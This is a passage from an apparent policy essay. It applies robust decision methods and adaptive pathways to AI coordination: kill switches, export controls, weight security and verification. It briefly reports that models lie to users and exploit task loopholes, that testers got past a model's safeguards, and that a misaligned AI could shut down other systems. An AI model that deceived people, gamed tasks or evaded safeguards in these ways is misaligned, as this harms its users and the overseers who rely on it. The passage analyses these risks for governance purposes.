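The mixed plan beats going alone when 55 + 30*p* > 60 + 10*p*, which simplifies to 20*p* > 5, or *p* > 0.25. The agreement plan beats the mixed plan when 40 + 55*p* > 55 + 30*p*, which simplifies to 25*p* > 15, or *p* > 0.60. So the mixed plan has the highest expected score when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.60.

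Two advisers who put *p* at 0.3 and 0.55 can therefore stop arguing, because they would choose the same plan.

### How easily the ranking changes

These results depend on guessed scores. Suppose that dividing the staff leaves the safety team too small to do its job, so the mixed plan scores 47 at the weak level instead of 55. Its expected score becomes 47 + 38*p*. It now beats going alone only if *p* is above about 0.46, but the agreement plan beats it whenever *p* is above about 0.41, so the mixed plan is no longer the best bet at any value of *p*. The developer should go alone if *p* is below about 0.44 and put its effort into an agreement if *p* is higher.

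Minimax regret still favours the mixed plan. Its largest regret has risen to 13, but the others are still at 25 and 20. If coordination can only be weak or strong, the mixed plan doesn't have the highest expected value at any value of *p*, so someone who thinks in expected values will call choosing it a mistake. The defence is that each of the other plans is a bet on one level of coordination, and the mixed plan limits the damage for a developer that has no idea which level to expect.

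A planner can work out how large an error in the scores would change the choice. With the original scores, an error of just over 5 points is enough to change the maximin choice, for instance if going alone really scores 54 at the weak level. No single error of less than 10 points changes the minimax regret choice. Few people could know any of these scores to within 5 points, so a planner should not rely much on the maximin result here.

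Leaving out a level can matter just as much. *AI 2040* gives odds for its scenarios from five of its authors, each as a range. The midpoints of those ranges are very roughly 60 percent for weak coordination, 30 for partial and 10 for strong, counting the scenario's domestic regulation and its sabotage plan as partial. With those odds, the expected scores are 62.5 for going alone, 54.5 for the agreement plan and 63.1 for the mixed plan. A planner who ignored the partial level would have odds of 60 to 10, which makes *p* about 0.14, and would go alone. Including the partial level tips the choice to the mixed plan, but its lead of 0.6 points is much smaller than the likely errors in the scores.

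### Whether the list of futures hides a forecast

Critics of robustness object that it relies on probabilities without stating them. A planner who claims to do without a forecast still has to decide which futures to list. If the planner removes the weak level from the table, the mixed plan is best under maximin and the agreement plan is best under minimax regret. Removing that level has the same effect as setting the probability of weak coordination to zero, even though the planner never mentioned a probability.

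The choice of plan can also depend on how finely the planner divides the futures. A planner who knows nothing about the odds might give each level the same weight, and the mixed plan then has the highest average, 70.7. But coordination can be weak in many ways. If the planner lists five of them separately, with the same scores in each, five of the seven futures have weak coordination. The average is then 62.1 for going alone and 61.7 for the mixed plan, so the choice changes even though the planner has learned nothing about the world.

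Water planners have run into this problem. *DMDU Overview and Approach* warns that a percentage risk of shortage can depend heavily on which river flows the analysts include. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities* uses the Colorado basin to make a similar point about studies that vary each factor evenly and independently to stay neutral between scenarios. Sampling evenly is itself an assumption, and it can affect which policies look most robust.

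Mogensen and Thorstad take the objection further. Planners can test robustness across probabilities instead of futures, by measuring the share of the range of *p* where a plan does well. Suppose an expected score of 65 is good enough. The mixed plan reaches it when *p* is above 0.33, or over 67 percent of the range from 0 to 1. The agreement plan reaches it over 55 percent of the range, and going alone over 50 percent. The mixed plan looks the most robust, but this measure gives every value of *p* the same weight. If the weights are probabilities, they average out to a *p* of 0.5, so the planner has made a forecast after all. Decades ago, the statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem with assigning probabilities to probabilities.

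Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply based on some philosophers' view that when the evidence is poor, even a perfectly rational person should have a range of probabilities, with no correct value inside it. In that case there is no true *p*, so the 67 percent measures only how much of the range supports the plan, not the chance that the true *p* falls in that part. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure that this will persuade people, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct value to know. The reply also seems to fail when a planner counts futures, as the Bureau of Reclamation did, because exactly one future will happen.

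The objection is strong against any claim that a plan is robust because it works in, say, 80 percent of futures. It is much weaker against scenario discovery, because "the agreement plan fails if coordination is weak" stays true whether the planner lists one future with weak coordination or five. So a developer can rely more on the conditions for failure than on the percentages, as long as its list of futures is wide enough to include the failures.

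### Why accept "good enough"

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for looking at options one at a time and stopping at the first that is good enough. This makes sense for somebody who is flat-hunting and can't visit every flat in the city. It's less obvious why a planner with all the plans in one table should settle for good enough, when it would be just as easy to look for the plan that is best over the widest range.

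The agreement plan is best over 40 percent of the range of *p*, compared with 35 percent for the mixed plan and 25 percent for going alone. But the mixed plan was good enough over the widest range, so the two approaches favor different plans.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend "good enough" by comparing the choice to an election in which each value of *p* is a voter. Choosing the plan that is most often best is like an ordinary election, where each voter names one favourite, while choosing the plan that is most often good enough is like *approval voting*, where voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. Ordinary elections suffer from vote-splitting. Suppose the developer's diplomats write an almost identical second version of the agreement plan, which scores 40.8 at the weak level and 94.8 at the strong one. Each version is now best over only about 20 percent of the range, and the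 mixed plan wins with 34 percent. It seems absurd that adding a second draft could make the agreement plan lose. Under approval voting, the second draft takes no votes from the first, because a voter can approve of both.

Minimax regret has a related weakness. Regret depends on which plans are being compared, so adding a plan that the rule rejects can still change which of the others it favours. A fourth plan might put everything into defending society against other developers' AI, and score 82, 50 and 30 at the three levels. Minimax regret would reject this plan, because its regret at the strong level is 65. But adding it raises the best score at the weak level from 60 to 82, which raises the mixed plan's largest regret to 27. The largest regret for going alone stays at 25, so the rule now favours going alone.

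For this reason Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed standard, which doesn't move when somebody adds a plan. Their other reason, which matters a great deal for AI, is that regret can be zero even in a catastrophe. This would happen if a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it. Similarly, if every plan scored between 5 and 10 at the weak level, a table of regrets would show almost nothing wrong there. A fixed standard would show that the developer has no acceptable plan for weak coordination and needs to think of a new one.

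Lempert, Popper and Bankes prefer regret because decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish next to the alternatives in hindsight. This is a real concern for a chief executive or a minister, but a weak reason to accept a measure that can miss a catastrophe.

Someone still has to choose the fixed standard, and in the example that choice largely determines which plan does best. If an expected score of 60 is good enough, going alone qualifies over the whole range of *p*. At 65 the mixed plan does best, and at 75 the agreement plan is slightly ahead. Because the standard could be chosen to favor any of these plans, the developer should set it before seeing the scores. The developer should also be able to say what the standard means in practice, such as "no more than a 1 percent chance of losing control of a deployed system".

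Satisficing also seems to let a planner pick either of two good-enough plans, even if one is better in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad agree that the planner should take the better one, and suggest using "good enough" to narrow the options and other grounds to choose among those left. They also admit that their comparison with elections shows only that approval voting is better than ordinary voting. Other voting systems might be better still, and some don't need a standard of "good enough".

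### The case for simply using a forecast

Many people who think about AI risk would regard most of this as unnecessary, because forecasters do put numbers on coordination. *AI 2040* does so, and Greenblatt puts numbers on the risk at each level. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate change: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". On that advice, planners would do their best with the numbers on AI, even though they will be rough.

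The argument is a good one, because maximin and minimax regret ignore anything the planner knows about how likely each level of coordination is. If strong coordination were 99 percent certain, the agreement plan would have an expected score of about 94 and the mixed plan about 85. Minimax regret would still choose the mixed plan, giving up nearly 10 points to guard against a 1 percent chance of weaker coordination.

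Expected value is also better at accounting for a developer's own influence on coordination. Decision theorists usually advise people to define possible futures that don't depend on their own choices, as Helgeson notes. A developer can't fully do that, because its choice of plan may affect whether its rivals cooperate. Suppose *p* is 0.2 if it goes alone, 0.3 if it adopts the mixed plan and 0.4 if it adopts the agreement plan. The expected scores are then 62, 64 and 62, so the mixed plan wins. If *p* were 0.2 under every plan, going alone would win. Maximin and minimax regret can't use this information, and it is strange to measure regret against the best plan for a given future when adopting that plan might have prevented that future.

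The usual objection to Broome's advice is that the plan that is best under a planner's favourite estimate can be terrible under others that the evidence allows. Suppose the developer's best guess for *p* is 0.7. It adopts the agreement plan, whose expected score is 78.5, compared with 76 for the mixed plan. If *p* is actually 0.2, the agreement plan's expected score is 51 and the mixed plan's is 61, so the developer has risked 10 points to gain 2.5.

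A careful user of expected value can answer that objection by including the doubt in the forecast. If there is a 30 percent chance that the right figure is 0.2, the developer should replace 0.7 with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55, which makes the mixed plan the best choice. A forecast that includes the forecaster's own doubts will often lead to the same cautious plan as minimax regret. But someone still has to supply the 30 percent, and planners who can't agree on *p* may not agree on that either.

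In the two-level version of the example, minimax regret and expected value both recommend the mixed plan to anyone who puts *p* between 0.25 and 0.60. Outside that range they disagree. If *p* is 0.1, expected value favors going alone, and the mixed plan's expected score is 3 points lower. If *p* is 0.9, expected value favors the agreement plan, and the mixed plan's expected score is 7.5 points lower. Whether to accept the lower expected score depends mostly on how good the forecast is. A developer whose advisers have independently arrived at 0.9, and can explain why, should probably act on it. If the 0.9 comes from one optimistic diplomat, it seems more reasonable to give up the 7.5 points to protect against the forecast being wrong.

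Rival companies and governments can't rely on one forecaster's number, as a company board might, because each has its own forecaster and some of them have reasons to exaggerate. They may still be able to agree that a plan is acceptable at every level of coordination they take seriously, so the tests are worth running even for people who would rather use expected value.

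## Sorting commitments into fixed and conditional ones

A developer that can't choose between whole plans can often still choose some of their parts. Each plan consists of measures, such as guarding a model against theft or paying for research on inspections, and some are worth taking whether coordination turns out weak or strong. The developer can adopt those now as *fixed commitments* and make the rest conditional on events. Some company policies already separate what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it would do if they joined in.

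Four tests help to sort the measures:

1. How much good does the measure do if coordination is weak?
2. How much good does it do if coordination is strong?
3. Can whoever adopts it reverse it later, along with its effects?
4. Does it make others more or less willing to coordinate?

A measure that does some good at both levels of coordination and doesn't drive others away is a candidate for a fixed commitment. A measure that helps at only one level should usually wait until that level looks likely. Reversibility matters most for measures that could go badly wrong. A planner can make almost any measure look robust by leaving out the future where it fails, so it helps to name a future in which each measure does harm.

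### Hedges that change what they guard against

The fourth test is the unusual one, and Assumption-Based Planning's distinction between shaping and hedging actions shows why planners need it. In a 2002 book, James Dewar, one of the method's developers, gives the example of a plan for a romantic dinner that depends on an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's in case it breaks down is a hedging action. Hedges are usually harder to think of because the planner has to imagine that a possible failure has already happened and plan from there.

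The agreement plan depends on rivals restraining themselves. A developer can also hedge against their refusal, but unlike a plan to borrow a neighbour's car if one's own breaks down, this hedge can provoke the refusal it guards against.

The scores from the earlier example show roughly how much this matters. The mixed plan scored 55 at weak coordination and 85 at strong, so if the probability *p* of strong coordination is 0.3, its expected score is 64. Suppose a hedge adds 4 points at the weak level and nothing at the strong one. If rivals ignore the hedge, the expected score rises to 66.8. If it alarms them and *p* falls to 0.2, the score is 64.2, which removes almost all the benefit. If *p* falls below about 0.19, the developer would have done better without the hedge.

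### Measures that help at both levels

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. If coordination is weak, a theft gives the leader's work to a rival and leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. If coordination is strong, a theft may let a group outside the agreement nearly catch up with the most advanced AI. Barnett and Scher list research on protecting algorithmic secrets, which is closely related to protecting weights, as helpful in all four of their trajectories.

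Even so, strong security would do harm in one of those trajectories, Threat of Sabotage, where peace depends on whether governments can see into each other's projects. A government that lost sight of a rival's project might attack it as a precaution. This is a reason to consider other ways to reassure a rival, but a poor reason to leave the weights exposed, since a company can't choose who steals them. Barnett and Scher expect that companies will fail to keep out foreign governments anyway if they stay on their current course.

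Outside evaluation and incident reporting take little effort and help show what is going on. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the legal researchers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock describe a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, but the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Rules that are this easy to reverse may not last, so a company that values reporting shouldn't wait for the government to require it.

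Reports can do harm if they leak, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help other attackers. Winter and Bullock would send sensitive details to a secure federal office and publish the rest.

Evaluation also helps governments and companies judge how careful the others are. British and American government testers already share results and sometimes test models together before release. The United States and China have much less information about each other. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When American government testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, they found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese officials have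 little reason to accept a rival government's tests without question, which is an argument for testers both sides trust. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, suggests that the two countries could begin a dialogue by sharing information about risks and ways to assess them, without expecting an agreement.

Alignment research is the main protection when nobody else is being careful, and under a strong agreement it is a large part of what the extra time is for. It is needed because models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The research does harm if developers speed up because they trust a method that looks sound but isn't. Outside evaluation reduces that danger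 but doesn't remove it.

Technology for verifying agreements is a harder case because it does little good while coordination is weak but is essential once coordination is strong. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²², but neither limit could be enforced without a way to find AI chips and check their use. According to the London think tank Chatham House, China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The most useful research is therefore on methods that show what the chips are doing without revealing the model.

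Such research costs little compared with training a leading model, and a developer can stop it at any time. It also takes years, so a developer that waits for an agreement before starting could have nothing to offer when governments want one. Installing the equipment is riskier, because Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. If the talks collapsed, a government might find it had helped a rival spy on it. So a company can make a fixed commitment to the research now and make installation conditional on an agreement.

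### Building an off switch before anyone agrees to use it

Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work, but they accept that governments don't. They mainly ask governments to preserve the option by building an *off switch*, the machinery for a halt. Building it commits nobody to using it, as Malo Bourgon of MIRI explained to Canadian MPs in testimony published on openparliament.ca.

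The argument rests on *option value*, the value of being able to do something later that one may not want to do now. People buy fire extinguishers for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building an off switch uses up 2 points, and that having it ready is worth 20 points if governments one day decide to halt. Building it is worthwhile if the chance of that decision is above 10 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance that someone abuses the switch, which would lose 30 points, the chance of a halt has to be above 17.5 percent. If the chance of abuse is 20 percent, the chance of a halt has to be above 40 percent. People who agree about how likely a halt is can therefore still disagree about building the switch, because they differ over whom they trust to hold it.

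Winter and Bullock support part of the argument, even though they call a treaty banning frontier AI development a bad policy. They want governments to spend almost without limit on the capacity to regulate, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing take years. They would accept even a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. But the capacity to inspect and regulate is far more limited than a global off switch, and their reasoning works best for measures whose main downside is the money spent. With an off switch, the risk of abuse is a bigger concern than the expense.

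In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The government's side said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The order came without published standards, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that access was restored about two weeks later.

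So a government can already very quickly stop the public from using a model, at least when the model runs on one company's servers. Stopping secret training, or a copy that has escaped, is much harder. The case also suggests that outside evaluation could do harm, because companies will be less willing to let testers in if a tester's finding can take a product off the market without any agreed standard.

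The following month, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the sponsors cited a breach by OpenAI's models of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Washington Examiner opinion piece responded with the headline *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). That is an overstatement, but the switch does need protecting. The dangers Barnett and Scher say to plan for include hackers and a misaligned AI shutting down other AI systems.

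A government would have less reason to shut down everything over one flaw if its kill switch could stop AI systems selectively. *The Law of Stop* (2026) objects to the image of a single button because stopping an AI system is as much a legal and institutional practice as a technical one, and is rarely all or nothing. Some commercial products already offer selective shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an AI agent or a whole company's account.

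More is at stake in the international versions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that would block training runs above an agreed size, using controls on chips, records of where they go and regulators with authority over them. Other proposals go further by giving each country a key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) presents something like this as desirable but assumes in its analysis that countries won't have it. The keys would deter cheating in peacetime, but in a war each side could use them as a weapon by switching off AI systems that the other's hospitals and power grid relied on.

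A domestic shutdown capacity is therefore worth building at any level of coordination, provided the law specifies who may use it, on what evidence and for how long. Exchanging keys should wait for a strong agreement.

### Whether to widen the lead

American export controls limit the sale of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Anthropic wants to tighten them. Its *2028* essay argues that Chinese developers have the talent to compete but too few chips. By one estimate it cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones. If the United States and its allies stopped these practices, Anthropic thinks they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

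The essay is mainly about keeping powerful AI out of the hands of an authoritarian government, but it also makes a safety argument. In a close race, companies feel pressure to skip precautions and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also expects China to engage more productively on safety if America is far ahead. If this is right, the controls both hedge against weak coordination and make strong coordination more likely, which would make them an unusually good measure. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from the policy, so the argument deserves checking, though that doesn't make it wrong.

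Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in his newsletter ChinAI with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He doubts that the next two years are decisive, because technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through economies and armies. Over a decade or more, the controls could push China to build its own advanced chips and supply chains, which later controls couldn't restrict. The controls could also undermine cooperation, especially if monitoring built into the chips becomes a useful way to verify agreements.

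Critics of the race for a lead often describe it as a *security dilemma*, in which one country's steps to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind until both are less safe. Some direct evidence comes from the article *MAD problem*, which reports that the Chinese delegation at talks in Geneva in 2024 refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its chip controls, according to people familiar with the talks. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, adds that fear of a rival's dominance leads governments to scrap safeguards at home, so a country that seeks a lead to protect itself can end up less safe.

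Anthropic's position holds only if export controls slow China down. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) think export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. The leader must also spend its extra time on safety, since a company that uses a 12-month lead to race further ahead is no safer than one with no lead. And the controls must not reduce the chance of an agreement with China so much that the harm outweighs their benefit. In the numerical example, where the hedge added 4 points at weak coordination, the controls meet this condition if they lower the chance of strong coordination by less than 11 percentage points.

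Ding's side has to believe that the controls reduce goodwill by more than that, or that they add little safety. It also has to believe that a closer race wouldn't make companies much more reckless. The case for this last belief is weak, because the result Ding cites concerns the number of teams, not how far ahead the first one is. In that model, by Armstrong and colleagues, when teams can't see one another's progress, adding teams makes matters worse at low levels of capability but better at higher ones.

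Both sides' arguments depend on how quickly AI changes the balance of power. If the change is slow, the long-term drawbacks of the controls matter more. In cybersecurity, at least, the change has been quick. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. That supports Anthropic's view that the change is fast, but it doesn't show how Beijing will respond.

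The Geneva story can support either side. A government that refuses to talk until the controls end is resisting pressure, but it is also showing that it would value their removal, and America could ask for inspections in return. China accepts the deal in *AI 2040* for a similar reason, though *AI 2040* is fiction and describes that outcome as unlikely.

The rules on chip exports are easy to change. Fortune (2026) reported that on December 9, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, subject to a 25 percent fee. The effects of tightening or loosening the controls are harder to reverse. America can't easily recall chips it has sold, and lifting the controls doesn't remove Chinese companies' reasons for wanting their own.

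People can support controls without wanting a race. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, mention tight controls as a way to keep AI development concentrated in the United States, where a domestic pause could buy more time for negotiations. The treaty by Scher and colleagues also includes controls among its measures to stop AI from spreading beyond the coalition. The reasonable course is to treat the present controls as conditional and say what China could do to have them eased, because tightening them whatever China does gives up their value in a negotiation.

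Commitments that depend on a lead over rivals should be conditional too. Dewar describes how he and his colleagues found in 1987 that a proposed American military doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the country would keep its lead in long-range weapons. Many AI safety plans also depend on a lead, including Greenblatt's Plan C, which uses the lead time for safety work. A developer can protect its lead through better security at any time, since theft doesn't benefit anyone it wants to reassure. Sabotaging rivals or racing to extend the lead is more dangerous, because a government that expects to be dominated may rush its own project or attack. The developer should also decide how many months of lead time to spend on safety before it gains them, while they are still easy to give up.

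### Pausing alone and releasing weights

A country that pauses alone gives up its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind. A smaller gap makes a pause less useful. A pause does harm if a less careful developer takes the lead and keeps it.

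Barnett and Scher still see a use for a domestic pause, because a government could use its remaining lead to negotiate. Because the pause would be expensive, it would also show that the government takes the danger seriously, which statements alone can't do. This is a shaping action, and it works only if the other side is willing to respond. A government should therefore prepare a pause in advance but begin it only when talks have a real chance, or when the danger at home is bad enough to justify stopping regardless of what others do.

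Releasing a model's weights to the public is the clearest failure on the third test. A company can stop offering a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded, and users can remove the model's safeguards. At the weak level, release has some benefits, because it lets outside researchers study a model and keeps a few companies or governments from controlling all of them. It also lets every rival build on the model without first training its own. At the strong level, a sufficiently capable open model could defeat an agreement, because hidden projects could build on it.

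Whether to release a model depends mostly on what the model can do. Barnett and Scher suggest one possible cut-off: whether the world could still operate an off switch if the model were public. A model with modest capabilities would easily meet it. A developer can commit now to testing every model before release and make each release conditional on the results.

The table sums up the ten measures. The ratings are rough, and someone who sides with Ding or Anthropic would change several of them.

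| Measure | Value if weak | Value if strong | Reversible? | Effect on others' willingness | Does harm if | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | High | High | Yes | Small | Peace depends on spying and sabotage | Fixed |
| Outside evaluation | Medium | High | Yes | Raises it | Governments use findings to punish companies arbitrarily | Fixed |
| Incident reporting | Medium | High | Yes | Raises it | Attackers obtain the reports | Fixed |
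| Alignment research | High | High | Mostly | Small | Developers trust a flawed method and speed up | Fixed |
| Verification technology | Low | High | Yes, before installation | Raises it | A rival uses it for spying | Research fixed, installation conditional |
| Emergency shutdown capacity | Medium | High | Partly | Raises it if shared fairly | A government or hacker abuses it | Domestic capacity fixed, shared keys conditional |
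| Chip export controls | Medium | High against outsiders, low between members | The rules, but not all effects | Disputed | China builds its own chips and rejects inspection | Conditional |
| Keeping a lead | High if spent on safety | Low | A lost lead is hard to regain | Disputed | A rival fears domination and rushes or attacks | Conditional |
| Unilateral pause | Low or negative | High if others join | The pause, but not the lost lead | May raise it | A less careful developer takes over | Conditional |
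| Open release of weights | Mixed | Low or negative | No | Lowers it for dangerous models | Terrorists or hidden projects use the model | Conditional on tests |

### Plans whose parts fail separately

A developer could adopt every fixed measure in the table and still have a fragile plan, because several measures may depend on the same assumption. Verification, the international off switch and export controls all work best while advanced AI needs large numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Barnett and Scher warn that this may not last. Better algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed, developers could spread their work over many small sites, and more countries could learn to make the chips.

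Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that chips remain a good point of control. If they do, each of three chip-based measures has a 70 percent chance of working, independently of the others. If they don't, all three fail. The chance that nothing works is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3³, or about 42 percent, and almost all of that comes from the chance that the shared assumption is false. Adding a fourth chip-based measure with the same odds would only lower the total to about 40 percent.

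Suppose a measure unrelated to chips, such as a better way of detecting deception in AI systems, replaces one of the three. Even if the new measure has only a 35 percent chance of working, compared with 42 percent overall for the one it replaces, the chance that nothing works falls to about 30 percent. A planner who ranked the measures individually and took the top three would have missed this.

Long chains of steps have the opposite weakness. A plan that needs five things to go right, each with an independent 90 percent chance, succeeds only 59 percent of the time. Planners can easily miss this because each step looks safe. For example, a developer might plan to keep its lead, use it to do automated alignment research, recognize whether the research has worked, and persuade its government to act on the result, but the later steps all depend on keeping the lead.

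A safety team that works on six things may do none of them well. Spreading effort in this way lowered the mixed plan's score at the weak level to 47, which erased its advantage in expected value. A small company might do better to choose two or three measures that fail for different reasons and leave the others to governments and research institutes that are better placed to carry them out.

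## Drawing the routes from one plan to another

A developer that adopts the mixed plan today may want to leave it in two years if rivals have agreed to restrain themselves or talks have failed. Its actions in the meantime will partly determine whether it still can. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a method that Haasnoot and her colleagues published in 2013, helps planners work out such changes in advance.

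### How to draw and read the map

The commuter who drives to work can draw her own map. She starts with the tipping point of her present plan, a 60-minute drive. Then she lists the plans that could follow and finds a tipping point for each. A toll road would save her 10 minutes, so it would get her to work on time until the ordinary drive took 70 minutes. The train would work until the ordinary drive took 90 minutes, because by then the road to the station would be jammed too. Moving closer to the office would work however bad the traffic became.

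| Plan | Works until the ordinary drive takes | Time left if traffic adds 1 minute a month | Time left if it adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 60 minutes | 20 months | 10 months |
| Toll road | 70 minutes | 30 months | 15 months |
| Train | 90 minutes | 50 months | 25 months |
| Move | No limit | No limit | No limit |

On the map, each plan is a horizontal line that stops at its tipping point, and vertical links show where she can switch plans. The scale along the bottom gives the driving time. She can write dates under it for slow and fast traffic growth. If her forecast changes, she only has to rewrite the dates. The link to the train must leave the driving line four months before that line ends, because of the waiting list for the station car park.

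Next she removes the dead ends. The toll company sells only three-year passes, and if she buys one she can't afford the train or a move. The toll road would keep her on time for another five to ten months, but then she would be late for more than two years, so she crosses it out.

That leaves two routes, "drive, then train, then move" and "drive, then move", which she can compare on cost and disruption. She decides to keep driving for now, with the train as her first fallback and moving as her second. To keep both fallbacks open, she has to start saving for a deposit and turn down the three-year lease on an expensive car.

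### The Thames Estuary

London's plan for holding back the sea was an early example of planning with pathways. It dates from 2012, a year before Haasnoot and her colleagues published their method. When a storm over the North Sea raises the water level at high tide, a storm tide runs up the Thames. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river in east London, closes when the water would otherwise spill over the walls upstream. The Barrier and the walls downstream of it have to be tall enough to hold back the storm tide. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, says these defences protect 1.42 million people.

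Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. It rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. If the faster rate continued, the sea would be about 30 centimetres higher in 2100 than in 2018. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a possible rise of up to 1.15 metres.

The present defences could stop meeting their goal in two ways. The Barrier could become too low to protect central London from a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. It could also wear out, because each closure adds to the strain on the gates and leaves less time to maintain them. The Environment Agency's limit is an average of 50 closures a year. Raising the walls upstream helps with the second problem, since the Barrier can then stay open on more high tides.

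The agency keeps the planned heights of the walls fixed and moves the dates, so it raises the walls sooner if the sea rises faster than expected. If projections worsen a great deal, it can switch to a different pathway. The options for the Barrier are to upgrade it where it stands, build a new one further downstream at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, or store floodwater.

Every five years the Environment Agency checks how the estuary has changed, and every ten years it updates the plan, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The ten indicators it tracks include sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of Barrier closures, the number of people and properties in the area, and public attitudes to flood risk.

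The ten-year review found that sea-level rise was accelerating and that the population of the area had grown by 14 percent. River flows also seemed to be increasing, but they vary so much naturally that the agency couldn't tell whether the change would last. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the new dates:

| Step | Plan of 2012 | Plan of 2023 |
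|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040, with 5 years of planning | 2040, with 10 to 15 years of planning |
| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what to do about the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

Only some of these changes are due to the sea. The agency moved the choice about the Barrier to an earlier date to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also has to start planning the downstream work between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, although the deadline for finishing it hasn't changed. In 2012 it had favoured upgrading the Barrier or building at Long Reach. When it recalculated, the options were much closer to one another in costs and benefits, so it decided to reassess them by 2030 and keep them all open until 2040.

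That may be too late. According to RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, unnamed officials say that the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They expect it to reach 50 closures a year by 2035. The 2023 plan allows 30 years between choosing a replacement and having it in use. If it takes that long, the government would have to choose by 2030 to have a new barrier in 2060, and should have chosen by 2020 to have one in 2050. The Environment Agency added a summary of its fifteen-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page in August 2026, the same month as the article, so the next reassessment will at least have recent data.

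Although the agency has watched sensible indicators and reviewed them regularly, it could still run out of time because it underestimated how long the work takes. AI developers would have less margin for the same mistake, since their plans may have to change within months.

### Four changes of plan for an AI developer

On a developer's map, the scale along the bottom shows the coordination level. Coordination can easily fall as well as rise, unlike the sea level in the Thames, so the map needs routes in both directions.

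In the worked example, only the agreement plan falls below a pass mark of 50, and only when coordination is weak. A developer on the mixed plan would therefore change plans only to get a better result and can take its time, while a developer on the agreement plan may have to change within days.

| Change | What must already exist | What it costs | What cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed to agreement | Willing rivals, tested ways to check compliance, working contacts between the parties | Part of the lead, and some of the developer's own safety work | Rivals keep whatever methods the developer reveals |
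| Mixed to go-alone | Secure weights, a safety team of full size, a decision on how to spend the lead | Goodwill and contacts with other parties | Any weights the developer releases openly |
| Agreement to go-alone, after a collapse | The same, kept ready throughout the agreement, and rules for the chips built under it | Possibly most of the new data centres | Published methods, and the skills rivals have gained |
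| Go-alone to a late agreement | Records of where chips are, an open channel to rivals, something to offer them | Whatever remains of the lead, and a larger inspection effort | Weights and methods that are already public |

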